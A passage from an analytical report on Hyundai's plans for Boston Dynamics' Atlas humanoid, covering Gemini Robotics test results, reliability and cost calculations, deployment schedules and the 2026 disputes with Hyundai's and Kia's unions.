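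Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* found a widening gap between reliable grippers and fragile humanlike hands, though the two were tested on different tasks and different robots. Still, an 89.6% success rate on precise insertion suggests that Atlas may not need humanlike finger movements for many car parts. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal and said robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

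Better movement control would fix only some of the failures. DeepMind tested how well its reasoning model, ER 2, gives instructions for a robot to carry out. ER 2 scored 60% when a vision-language-action model (VLA) controlled the robot and 74% when a person did. If both tests used the same tasks and scoring, the VLA's weaker control explains about 14 of the 40 points lost, and the other 26 came from poor instructions or from tasks that even a person could not do through the robot.

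### More than 200 tasks for version 2.5

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November, on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquid with a pipette. Its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, described these as laboratory results.

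These gains are relative, so a rise in success rate from 40% to 80% counts as a 100% gain. We can't tell from them how often the robots succeeded. The speed gain means that a job that took a minute now takes 46 to 50 seconds.

智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates for seven of the tasks, without the number of attempts:

| Task | Baseline model | Version 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
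| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep trash into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvements are large, but these seven tasks are probably not typical of the 200. Five of them started from zero, so any success is an infinite relative gain, while the average gain for each type of task was at most 100%.

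The table also can't be compared directly with the July results. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at a dustpan task 32% of the time in July, while the baseline model scored zero in November. Either the baseline was a different model or DeepMind changed the task, the robot or the definition of success.

Part of the progress came from Gemini 4 Argon, the general model that DeepMind used to speed up development. Argon built simulated copies of real scenes and generated thousands of variations for practice. It also analyzed videos of failed attempts and suggested causes, and DeepMind tested the resulting fixes in simulation and on real robots. Such analysis could save Hyundai's engineers a lot of time diagnosing failures themselves.

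### The Mercedes-Benz trial

DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz ran the bracket-sorting trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 as a proof of concept on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from a bin of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. This is parts sequencing, the first job Hyundai wants Atlas to do, although rigid brackets are easier to handle than cables or trim panels that scratch.

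In the trial, the reasoning model tracked the workflow while version 2.5 controlled the robot's hands and arms, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). This is good evidence that the two models can work together in a plant, but weaker evidence about whether the robot can walk while carrying a part, because accounts of the trial describe only hand and arm movements.

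Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance improved considerably after a few weeks of post-training (further training for a particular job). Performance then dropped only slightly when the robot moved to Mercedes's real production line. The small drop is encouraging for Hyundai, which trains Atlas on copied workstations at RMAC and will also have to move it to a real production line.

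凤凰网科技 noted that DeepMind had not disclosed how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. The 96% success rate is much less reliable if it comes from only a few attempts. If Apollo 2 succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as 80%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate would almost certainly be between 94% and 98%.

It also matters what DeepMind counted as one attempt. EconoTimes reported the rate for "pick-and-pack operations", which suggests that each bracket counted separately. If an attempt instead meant filling a container with ten brackets, the success rate for each bracket would be much higher:

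0.96^(1/10) ≈ 99.6%

Apollo 2 sorted the brackets autonomously, but people may still have picked up dropped brackets, untangled the bin or restarted the robot between attempts. The reports do not define a failure. Dropping a bracket on the floor delays the work by a few seconds, but putting one in the wrong place may lead a worker to fit it to the wrong car.

### What 96% means on a production line

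One online commenter, quoted by 智东西, wrote that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. How much it matters depends on how many parts have to go right in a row. Suppose that 96% is the success rate for each part, and that failures are independent, meaning one failure does not make the next more or less likely. The chance of handling n parts in a row without a failure is then

P = pⁿ

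where p is the success rate for one part. For a rack of 20 parts and a robot that handles 60 parts an hour, this gives:

| Success per part | 20 parts in a row | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 44% | 2.4 | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.06 | About 17 hours |

At a 96% success rate, more than half of the racks would have at least one failure. If a worker needs three minutes to reach the robot and fix each problem, 2.4 failures an hour would take about seven minutes of the worker's time. One person could therefore look after several robots, as long as the robots signal when they need help and the line has enough spare parts to cover the wait. The plant would save almost nothing if someone had to watch each robot for mistakes.

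High reliability also takes a long time to prove. Showing that a robot fails on fewer than 0.1% of attempts takes about 3,000 successes in a row, ten times as many as showing that it fails on fewer than 1%. At 60 parts an hour, 3,000 successes would take 50 hours.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose nine bins in ten cause no trouble, but the brackets in the tenth are tangled and the robot fails on 40% of them. The robot still averages a 96% success rate and 2.4 failures an hour. But if each rack takes its 20 parts from a single bin, about 90% of the racks will have no failures, instead of the 44% expected if failures were independent. The remaining racks will have about eight failures each. A plant could deal with this by checking for tangled bins before they reach the robot, which would be cheaper than improving the model.

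### When the robot corrects its own mistakes

Retries raise these rates, as they did in the earlier example of a 30-step job. With one retry, the success rate for each part becomes

q = p + (1 − p) · d · r

where p is the success rate of the first attempt, d is the share of failures that the robot notices and r is the success rate of the retry.

Google DeepMind reported that ER 2 judged correctly whether a task had succeeded in 82.4% of cases from video and 87.7% from images. As a rough estimate, suppose it notices 82.4% of failures on the line:

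| Recovery | Success per part | 20 parts in a row | Failures left per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 44% | 2.4 |
| Notices every failure, retry succeeds 96% of the time | 99.8% | 97% | 0.1 |
| Notices 82.4%, retry succeeds 96% of the time | 99.2% | 85% | 0.5 |
| Notices 82.4%, retry succeeds 50% of the time | 97.6% | 62% | 1.4 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because whatever made the first attempt fail is often still there for the second. For example, a tangled bracket stays tangled, and a dropped one may land out of the robot's reach, though the robot could take another from the bin.

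Unnoticed failures are more serious than false alarms. In this example, the robot would miss about 0.4 failures an hour, or three or four in an eight-hour shift, and send the rack on as if it were complete. If ER 2 also misjudged 17.6% of the successful placements, it would order about ten needless retries an hour. A scale or barcode scanner at the rack could probably check a known set of parts more reliably than a general model.

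These calculations may also overstate Apollo 2's reliability. The reasoning model was already tracking the workflow in the Mercedes trial, so the 96% may include parts that the robot got right only on a second try. In that case, the first-attempt rate was lower than 96%, and adding another retry would help less than the table suggests.

### From Apollo 2 to Atlas

DeepMind's humanoid results in 2026 come from Apollo 2. Parada reported no result for Atlas in July, and accounts of version 2.5 describe work on Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo. Apollo 2's 96% is a reason to expect that Atlas can learn the same job, but it doesn't estimate how well Atlas would do, because Atlas is taller than most humanoids and has different hands.

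A Gemini model has also controlled a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. *CLIFT* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini Robotics On-Device set the joint angles of a Unitree G1's arms and hands, and the speed and direction of its body. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, turned these commands into joint movements and kept the robot balanced. Boston Dynamics used a similar arrangement to run Toyota's model on Atlas. Both systems used action chunks of 1.6 seconds, but the G1 finished each chunk before planning the next.

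The G1's tasks, done at a table, included packing a box and inserting a bottle into a cup carrier. The robot's body kept shifting as it balanced, which moved its cameras and hands, and a small error could make the bottle tilt or miss its slot. Atlas will have the same difficulty when it leans over a rack, and results from the Franka arms don't measure how well a model handles it.

A model moved to a new robot may also still fail often after its first few hours of training. Google DeepMind (2026) found that as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 received more hours of data for each task, its success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on a robot from Dexmate and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a hobbyist arm. The previous version reached only 33.3% and 6.7% on the same robots, so the new one learns much faster. But a robot that handled 60 parts an hour with a 75.6% success rate on each would fail almost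 15 times an hour, and it would complete a rack of 20 without a failure about once in 270 tries.

Apollo 2 needed weeks of further training for the bracket job, although DeepMind had worked with Apptronik's humanoids since at least 2025. Those weeks are a better guide than Hyundai's "under a day" to how long it takes to train a robot that a production line can depend on.

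## Hyundai's plans for Atlas: tasks, numbers and cost

Hyundai plans to have Atlas sequence parts at HMGMA from 2028 and assemble components by 2030. It eventually plans to use more than 25,000 of the robots in Hyundai and Kia plants. Sequencing alone would probably not require that many, so deployment on that scale depends on whether Atlas can learn assembly.

### How parts sequencing works

A car line usually builds different versions of a model one after another, and each version needs its own parts. Suppose a door handle comes in eight colors, with or without a keyless-entry sensor, for the left or right side and for the front or rear door. That makes

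8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 versions

Keeping bins for every version of the handle beside the line would take up too much space, and the worker who fits the handles would waste time searching. The plant therefore sorts the handles somewhere else. There, a worker has a list of the cars the line will build next and bins that each hold one version. The worker reads the first entry, finds the right bin, checks the handle for damage and puts it in the first slot of a rack, then fills the other slots in the order of the list. A cart takes the full rack to the line, where the assembly worker takes the handles in order without looking up each car.

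Skipping a part can be worse than picking the wrong one. A wrong handle affects one car, but if the sequencer skips a handle and puts the next one in its slot, every later handle on the rack is out of place until somebody notices.

A line that builds 60 cars an hour needs 240 door handles an hour, which gives a single worker or robot 15 seconds for each. A robot that took a minute per handle could do only a quarter of the work. The plant can keep full racks in reserve so that short interruptions don't stop the line. If the reserve lasts 20 minutes, for example, Atlas can stop for five.

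Ordinary factory robots repeat a movement very accurately, but they need every part to arrive in the same position. Engineers would have to build equipment to position all 64 handles, and rebuild some of it whenever a supplier changed the packaging or Hyundai changed the model. A person can pull a handle out of a plastic bag, or from the bottom corner of a nearly empty bin, without that equipment. Boston Dynamics says Atlas can also start work without the bolted-down infrastructure typical of industrial automation. Atlas will also have to compete with camera-guided arms, which can already pick some loose parts.

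### Why assembly is harder

Assembly requires more precision. An 8-millimeter bolt in an 8.5-millimeter hole has a quarter of a millimeter to spare on each side. In the earlier example of DeepMind's reasoning model, one step on its image scale was about 1.7 millimeters at a distance of 1.5 meters, almost seven times as much. A robot that relied on such an image would often miss the hole. It has to find the hole by touch, for instance by sliding the tip of the bolt across the panel until it drops in.

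This takes force control, in which the software regulates how hard the hand pushes as well as where it goes. One common method makes the hand behave like a spring:

F = k · (x_target − x)

Here F is the force, x the hand's actual position, x_target the position it aims for and k the stiffness. Suppose the robot misjudges the position of a trim panel by 2 millimeters. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimeter, it presses on the panel with 40 newtons, which may leave a mark. With a stiffness of 2, it presses with only 4 newtons. But if a clip needs 50 newtons to snap in, the softer hand has to aim 25 millimeters beyond the surface, and it lurches forward when the clip gives way. The robot therefore has to be soft while it searches and switch at the right moment to a higher stiffness for pressing.

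Atlas has a further difficulty because nothing bolts it to the floor. If it pushes a clip with 50 newtons at a height of 1.2 meters, the clip pushes back, and the center of pressure under its feet moves toward its heels by

(50 × 1.2) / (90 × 9.8) ≈ 0.07 meters

or 7 centimeters. Atlas has to lean forward or put one foot back before it pushes, and then catch itself when the clip snaps in.

An assembly robot also has to keep up with the line. At 60 cars an hour, a new car arrives every minute whether or not the robot has finished with the last one, and a car moving at 10 centimeters a second travels 6 meters in that minute. If a sequencing robot falls behind, the line can draw on the reserve of full racks, but if an assembly robot does, the line has to stop or the car moves on without the part. Assembly mistakes can also be harder to find. The next worker may notice a sequencing mistake such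 as a white handle on a black car, but a half-seated connector behind a panel may go unnoticed until the car reaches its owner.

Hyundai's target for 2030 may be easier than this. Hyundai Motor Group promised "component assembly", which Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) described as assembling vehicle components. Atlas could do that at a fixed bench, joining several parts into a unit that then goes to the line. Atlas would still need force control, but it would not have to keep up with a moving car. Hyundai also wants Atlas to take on heavy loads and more complex operations, but gave no date for these.

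### The schedule during 2026

Hyundai kept its start date of 2028 throughout the year, while its plans for the number of robots became more specific. The table's May entry comes from a Hyundai Motor Group investor presentation, the August entry from Hyundai Motor Company (2026) and WardsAuto, and the September entry from Lee.

| 2026 | Hyundai's plan |
|---|---|
| January | Sequencing at HMGMA from 2028 and component assembly by 2030; capacity to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028; demand for "tens of thousands" of Atlas robots |
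| May | More than 25,000 robots for the group's own use; a US factory for several kinds of robot, opening in 2028 with an initial capacity of 30,000 a year |
| August | Atlas at HMGMA from 2028; US robot production from 2028, at a site Hyundai had yet to settle on |
| September | About 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide "over the next few years"; parts assembly by 2030 |

Hyundai's July statement on SoftBank's shares concerned the ownership of Boston Dynamics, and the August plan kept the same dates for Atlas.

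The location of the robot factory became less certain. Axios reported in January that Hyundai would build the robots at HMGMA, but in August 2026 Jose Muñoz, who heads Hyundai Motor, said the company was still "actively looking for opportunities". That leaves little time to open the factory in 2028, though Boston Dynamics can build the first robots at its headquarters, where it said in January that production would begin immediately.

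Hyundai's chair, Euisun Chung, seems to expect full production later than 2028. In April, The Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung* (2026) reported his forecast that Atlas production would reach 30,000 a year by 2030. The two dates are compatible if the factory opens in 2028 and takes two years to reach full output, as new factories often do.

Kia's plant in Georgia will be the second to receive Atlas. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* gives the start date as the second half of 2029. If Hyundai keeps to this schedule, only two plants will have Atlas robots at the beginning of 2030, and most of the 25,000 robots will arrive later.

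### Plans, capacity, orders and deliveries

News reports often mention the two figures together, but 25,000 is a total over several years and 30,000 is a yearly production capacity.

| | Number | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Planned use | More than 25,000 Atlas robots | Start dates for two plants, no completion date |
| Factory capacity | 30,000 robots a year | Factory not yet built; other robots will share the capacity |
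| Orders | 25,000, according to Muñoz | No published contracts |
| Deliveries | Not published | Robots in training at RMAC; a fleet promised to DeepMind; none in regular production |

Muñoz said customers had already guaranteed the first 25,000 orders, WardsAuto reported. In May, Hyundai had described the same number as "captive demand", meaning demand from its own companies, so the customers are almost certainly Hyundai and Kia. These orders make the factory less risky to build, but they are weaker evidence that Atlas is worth its price than orders from independent companies would be, because the group profits from making the robots as well as from using them.

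At full capacity, Hyundai's planned factory could build the 25,000 Atlas robots in ten months. The Investor, a South Korean business site, calculated that they would take up 83% of the 30,000 robots Hyundai wants to make each year, but that would be true only if Hyundai installed them all in one year. After that, Hyundai would need outside customers, orders for other robots or steady demand for replacements to keep the factory running at that rate.

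Sequencing could occupy only a small part of this fleet. Hyundai says the group sells more than seven million vehicles a year. Suppose each one needs 100 sequenced parts, a robot handles one part a minute, and each robot works 4,000 hours a year. The whole group would then need

(7,000,000 × 100) / (60 × 4,000) ≈ 2,900 robots

Even if the real number of parts were two or three times as high, most of the 25,000 robots would still be without work. In May, Hyundai listed assembly as well as sequencing alongside the 25,000 figure. If Atlas takes longer to learn assembly than Hyundai expects, the company will have to find other jobs for the robots, such as loading machines, or buy far fewer of them.

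The planned supply of actuators also looks too small for 30,000 Atlas robots. Hyundai Mobis wants to make at least 350,000 actuators a year in the United States from 2028, or about 12 per robot. Industry sources cited by The Investor expected each Atlas to need more than ten. But Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, and even if its two hands account for 26 of them, 30 remain. With one actuator for each of those 30, 350,000 would be enough for only about 11,700 robots. Hyundai may plan to buy more actuators elsewhere or expand the actuator plant. It may also expect to use much of the robot factory's capacity for simpler robots.

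### The agreement with GlobalFoundries

In November 2026, GlobalFoundries agreed to test Atlas through Boston Dynamics' early adopter program. It is the first company outside the car industry to do so, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). From early 2027, the two companies will look for suitable jobs, assess what integration would require and begin testing and training for specific tasks.

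They have not announced a purchase. IT之家's *波士顿动力人形机器人首次进入半导体制造领域，Atlas明年在格罗方德工厂测试* (2026) noted that they had not disclosed the tasks or the number of robots, and the South Korean site Newsway reported that they had not set a date for commercial use.

Some headlines gave a different impression. The Korea Daily used "deployed" in its headline and wrote in a photo caption that testing was underway, but its article reported that the Atlas tests would start early the next year. iNews24 also announced in its headline that Atlas was going into the chip plant, but its article was about tests in 2027.

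GlobalFoundries has used Boston Dynamics' Spot robot in Vermont for more than four years. Two more Spots have made over 90,000 inspections in Singapore since April, with a 99% success rate, and GlobalFoundries will extend the inspections to plants in New York State and Dresden. Boston Dynamics therefore has a customer that already knows how to work with its robots, though the 99% success rate covers only inspections.

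A chip plant will test Atlas in ways that a car plant does not, and iNews24 pointed to the strict cleanliness and safety rules and the dense layout of equipment and pipes. Spot works in Singapore's sub-fab, the utility space below the production floor. Atlas might start there too, because its joints and feet would have to shed almost no particles in the cleanroom above.

Boston Dynamics told Lee that it was also in talks with companies in aerospace, food and drink, logistics and life sciences. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas* lists machine tending (loading and unloading production machines) and order building among the robot's next tasks, and says the company will start with a small number of early adopters. Hyundai may later sell robots through its car dealers, and its finance company is studying whether to offer customers loans to buy them.

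### What an Atlas might cost

Boston Dynamics has not published a price or running costs for Atlas. The Investor cited industry estimates that each robot would cost $130,000 to $140,000 to make in early mass production, and about $30,000 once the company had built more than 50,000. The Asia Business Daily gave almost the same figures without naming a source. These are production costs, so a customer's price would also have to cover service, some development costs and a profit.

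Notebookcheck expected the cost to fall more slowly, to $130,000 by 2030. It also reported that analysts consider a robot at that price still too expensive to replace a skilled worker.

Manufacturers often find that cost falls by a similar percentage each time their total output doubles:

C(n) = C₀ · (n / n₀)^(−b)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth robot, C₀ is the cost of an early robot, number n₀, and b measures how fast the cost falls. If the thousandth Atlas costs $135,000 and the 50,000th costs $30,000, b is about 0.38 and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 23%, which is ambitious but not unheard of. If the $135,000 applies to the 5,000th robot instead, each doubling would have to cut the cost by 36%, which would be exceptional.

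On the more favorable assumption, the 25,000th robot would cost about $39,000. Hyundai's own demand could therefore bring most of the savings, but reaching $30,000 would take another 25,000 robots. Actuators, which The Investor put at roughly 60% of material costs, would also have to become much cheaper. Even if materials made up the entire $30,000, Hyundai could spend only $18,000 on actuators, or $600 each for a robot with 30 of them.

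### Can customers recover the cost in two years?

When Boston Dynamics introduced the product version in January, it wrote that "most customers will see ROI within the first two years of adoption", much as with Spot and Stretch. The company did not publish a calculation to support this forecast. "See ROI" (return on investment) could mean that customers recover the whole price within two years, or only that they begin to benefit by then. The May presentation gave an average payback of two years alongside figures for more than 500 existing customers, who use Spot and Stretch. No customer has had the new Atlas in regular production long enough to test the claim.

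The estimated price is not evidence that Atlas pays for itself within two years either. Securities analysts in Seoul arrived at $130,000 to $140,000 by assuming that employers want to recover their money in that time, according to AI CERTs, a training company's website.

A calculation with other assumptions is more useful. The yearly saving from one robot is

S = H · w · q − U

where H is the number of hours it works, w the hourly cost of a worker, q the robot's output per hour as a share of a worker's, and U the yearly cost of upkeep. All the figures that follow are assumptions, not data from Hyundai. Suppose Atlas works 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days, and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour. It produces 70% as much as a person and needs $20,000 of upkeep. It then saves

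4,000 × $30 × 0.7 − $20,000 = $64,000 a year

so a customer could pay up to $128,000 and recover the money in two years. That is slightly less than the estimated early production cost, before any profit for Boston Dynamics.

People also have to supervise the robots. Playter expected that customers would still need staff to manage and maintain them, as The Decoder reported. If each robot takes up 10% of a worker's time, supervision costs 0.1 × 4,000 × $30 = $12,000 a year. The highest price that allows a two-year payback then depends on output and supervision as follows:

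| Output compared with a worker | No supervision | 10% of a worker's time | 25% of a worker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80,000 | $56,000 | $20,000 |
| 70% | $128,000 | $104,000 | $68,000 |
| 90% | $176,000 | $152,000 | $116,000 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $176,000 | $140,000 |

Each additional 10 percentage points of output adds $24,000 to the affordable price, and each 10 points of a worker's time spent helping the robot subtracts the same amount. A robot that gets faster but needs more help may therefore be worth no more than before. In the earlier example of a robot with a 96% success rate, one worker spent about seven minutes an hour, or 12% of their time, fixing its failures. That much help would lower the price in the main example from $128,000 to about $99,000. Spot needs far less help, running for 3,000 hours between human interventions, according to Boston Dynamics.

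The number of shifts matters even more. With one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, and the same upkeep, the robot in the main example saves only $22,000 a year, which supports a price of $44,000. Higher wages shorten the payback time. The Seoul analysts' comparison used Samsung Securities' figure of $80,000 a year for one worker, at which a $130,000 robot would pay for itself in 1.6 years. But this assumes that Atlas works as fast as a person and costs nothing to run. At 70% output and with $20,000 of upkeep, the robot would pay for itself in 3.6 years on one shift and 1.4 years on two.

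If setup (preparing the workstation, training and testing) costs $20,000 per robot, the affordable price in the main example falls to $108,000. The robot also has to last at least the 8,000 hours it works in those two years. Notebookcheck doubted that a humanoid could be both cheap and durable.

Hyundai also plans to offer its robots by subscription, with maintenance and software updates included. In the main example, Atlas does work worth $84,000 a year, so a customer would save money at any fee below $7,000 a month, not counting the cost of supervision and setup. Under a subscription, Hyundai would bear much of the risk that the robot breaks down often or wears out early.

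Cheaper robots would make the two-year claim much easier to meet, but they would still need to be reliable. At $50,000, the robot in the main example would pay for itself in about nine months. A robot at the same price that worked at half a person's speed and took up a quarter of a worker's time would take five years to do so.

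## The response of Hyundai's and Kia's unions

Much of the savings expected from Atlas would come from wages, and Hyundai's South Korean workers have a union that can stop production. During 2026 the union sought a veto over humanoid robots. It ended the year's wage talks with a promise of information and 500 new jobs.

### From a warning in January to strikes in July

On January 22, just over two weeks after Hyundai showed the new Atlas in Las Vegas, the union told its members in a letter that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without its agreement. ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) reported that the union also attacked Hyundai for moving production to Georgia, which it said was already threatening jobs at two Korean factories.

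The union accused Hyundai of wanting robots so it could cut labor costs. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) gave an estimate of up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year to maintain a humanoid, far less than a worker's wage. That excludes the price of the robot, but on the earlier cost estimates, an Atlas that matched a worker's speed and needed little help would still pay for itself in about two years. The union is therefore right that Hyundai has a financial motive to replace workers with robots.

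Hyundai replied that the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid. In its January strategy announcement, which Boston Dynamics (2026) also published, the group described robots that assist and collaborate with people. But people earn wages for repetitive work such as parts sequencing, and a worker who does it all day could welcome the change only if Hyundai had another job to offer.

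Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted on June 24 to authorize a strike. Stan (2026) put the figure at 92% in *Hyundai robot strike*. Both can be right if 92% is the share of votes cast and about 94% of members voted.

The two accounts also differ on what the union wanted. Stan described a veto over robots, while Lee quoted a demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". A veto would let the union keep robots out, whereas under a guarantee Hyundai could install any number of them if nobody lost a job or income.

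From July 13 to 15, workers on each shift stopped two hours early. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026), a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, presented the stoppage as a strike against Atlas. But Huxiu's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026) pointed out that pay, profit sharing and the retirement age were still the main issues. The union had also been willing to strike before Hyundai announced its factory plans for Atlas, holding 16 hours of partial strikes in 2025.

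One of the union's pay demands concerned automation. It wanted a fixed monthly salary for some workers, because robots could reduce their hours without replacing them. For example, a worker who earned $20 an hour for 40 hours a week and time and a half for another 10 would make $1,100 a week. If robots took over the overtime, the worker would keep the job but make $800, or 27% less.

### What the union got in August

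The union staged an eight-hour strike on August 21, its first full-day walkout in ten years. By then each member had struck for a total of 60 hours. Industry sources cited in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) estimated that Hyundai had lost 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales because of the stoppages.

Negotiators reached a deal on August 25, and members approved it on August 31. According to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026), 61.55% of those who voted were in favor. These 19,183 people made up slightly under half of the union's 39,638 members.

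| What the union wanted | What the reported terms provide |
|---|---|
| No robots without its agreement | Information about new technology, and a joint response to changes in the industry |
| Guaranteed employment as AI spreads | 500 new technical workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| A fixed monthly salary for some workers | In July, a joint study and further talks |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | A later retirement age if the law changes |
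| Bonuses worth 30% of last year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares |

The entry on monthly salaries comes from Ahn (2026), who expected any change to take considerable time. The rest of the deal has more definite terms on money than on robots. Hyundai promised to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes", which obliges the company to tell the union about a plan for Atlas but not to change the plan. None of the reported terms protects existing workers from dismissal if a robot takes over their task. Hyundai also announced that both sides considered robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) essential to the company's survival, a view very different from the union's position in January.

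*Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) counted new technology among the key issues that had delayed the deal and described the 500 jobs as a response to fears of job losses. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) similarly interpreted the deal as a trade between the speed of automation and job security. Robots are probably not the only reason for the hiring, since iNews24 reported that Hyundai was about to reassign many workers while it rebuilt a plant and another production line.

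The union made a similar exchange in 2023, when it accepted a new way of making car bodies in an agreement that also included 800 technical hires, as Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement* reported. Lee Sang-heon, who heads employment policy at the International Labour Organization, called the union's opposition to Atlas a "typical bargaining tactic" in an interview covered by People Matters' *Hyundai’s humanoids plan sparks union protests*. The 2023 agreement supports his view. The strikes are also consistent with it, since a threat is useful in bargaining only if the union is prepared to carry it out. Lee advised workers to learn new skills and coexist with robots, but his advice depends on Hyundai having enough other work for those who retrain.

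### Kia's settlement without a strike

Kia's union has called for a body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads. In this year's talks it also asked for retirement at 65, a four-and-a-half-day week and bonuses worth 30% of operating profit. *파업 하루 앞두고"…기아, 6년 연속 무분규 잠정합의* (송, 2026) reports that 82% of the union's members backed a strike in July. The union set partial strikes for August 26 to 28 but reached a tentative agreement the day before they were due to begin.

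Alongside the pay deal, Kia and its union signed a separate agreement on preventing serious accidents and protecting jobs. They promised to respond together to changes in the industry and to make Kia more competitive to support stable employment. The reported terms don't create a new body to deal with AI or guarantee a minimum number of jobs. They also tie job security partly to competitiveness, which Kia could later cite as a reason to install robots.

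Kia's members approved the package on August 28. iNews24 reported 64.1% support for the pay terms and 63.1% for the collective agreement, with more than 90% of the 24,710 members voting.

### What Korean law allows

A South Korean union can legally strike once a majority of its members have voted for a strike and state mediation has failed. Hyundai's union met the second condition on June 25, when the labor mediation committee suspended its work on the dispute. The committee's decision did not settle whether Hyundai may use Atlas.

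Strikes over pay fit easily into this system, but strikes against new machinery used to be riskier, because Korean courts generally treated the decision to introduce it as management's own, even when it affected jobs. The "yellow envelope law", in force since March 2026, extended the definition of a labor dispute to management decisions that affect working conditions. It also limits the damages a company can claim from a union over a strike. As part of the August deal, Hyundai withdrew all ten of its damages and asset-seizure cases against the union.

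The law therefore makes it safer to strike over Atlas, but it does not give the union a veto. Hyundai can bargain, refuse the union's terms and accept a strike. Experts cited in The Korea Times' *‘Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026) thought the law might slow automation, or speed it up if companies rushed to install robots before it took effect. Hyundai could not have rushed to install Atlas, because the robot was not ready for regular factory work when the law took effect in March.

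A collective agreement can give a union more rights than the law does. At large Korean companies, these agreements commonly require talks with the union before new technology changes people's jobs, and some require a joint decision. Hyundai and its union postponed one of their main disputes, over regular bonuses, to next year's bargaining on the collective agreement. The union will have another chance in that bargaining to seek written rules on robots before Atlas starts regular work in 2028.

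### Why the first robots are outside the union's reach

The union has been fighting over robots that have no arrival date at its members' plants. The two plants with start dates for Atlas, HMGMA and Kia's American factory, are both in Georgia. Ahn reported in July that Hyundai had not decided whether to use humanoids in South Korea at all.

HMGMA opened in 2024 without a union and still appears to have none. In the United States, an employer whose workers have no union has no duty to bargain over automation. If HMGMA's workers voted to unionize, Hyundai would normally have to negotiate over the effects of the robots, such as transfers and severance pay, but not always over the decision to install them.

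The Korean union can still pressure Hyundai by stopping production at home, but vetoing robots in Korean plants would not protect its members from competition with HMGMA, Hyundai's plant in Georgia. Hyundai plans to raise HMGMA's capacity to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028. If some of those cars replace exports from South Korea, Korean workers will lose work even if Atlas never enters their factories. Keeping robots out of Korean plants could also give Hyundai another reason to expand in the United States.

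HMGMA was highly automated before Atlas arrived. According to Huxiu, it began production with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or roughly one robot for every two people, compared with about one for every seven at a traditional car plant. Most of the robots weld or move parts, while people do the flexible assembly and quality checks. Atlas is meant to take on some of the work that people still do, which helps explain why a union whose members have worked alongside welding robots for decades objects to it.

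In *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* (2026), Korea JoongAng Daily contrasted Hyundai with Tesla, which has no company-wide union, and wrote that even Europe's strong unions had not seriously obstructed humanoids. Its most detailed example, an 11-month trial at BMW, took place in South Carolina, so it doesn't show how European unions respond. The other example, Mercedes-Benz's Apollo, was in Hungary but was only a test, which threatens fewer jobs than Hyundai's plan for 25,000 robots. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, told the newspaper that German unions understood the benefits of robots and that Korean companies should bring unions on board. Her federation represents the robot industry, but the advice is sensible for Hyundai because Atlas will need experienced workers to demonstrate tasks and report its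 mistakes.

### How many jobs are exposed

The Hyundai and Kia unions have 64,348 members between them, so the planned fleet of 25,000 robots equals 39% of their membership. A robot can work more than one shift, however. If each does 70% as much as a person over two shifts, the fleet could do the work of

25,000 × 2 × 0.7 = 35,000 people

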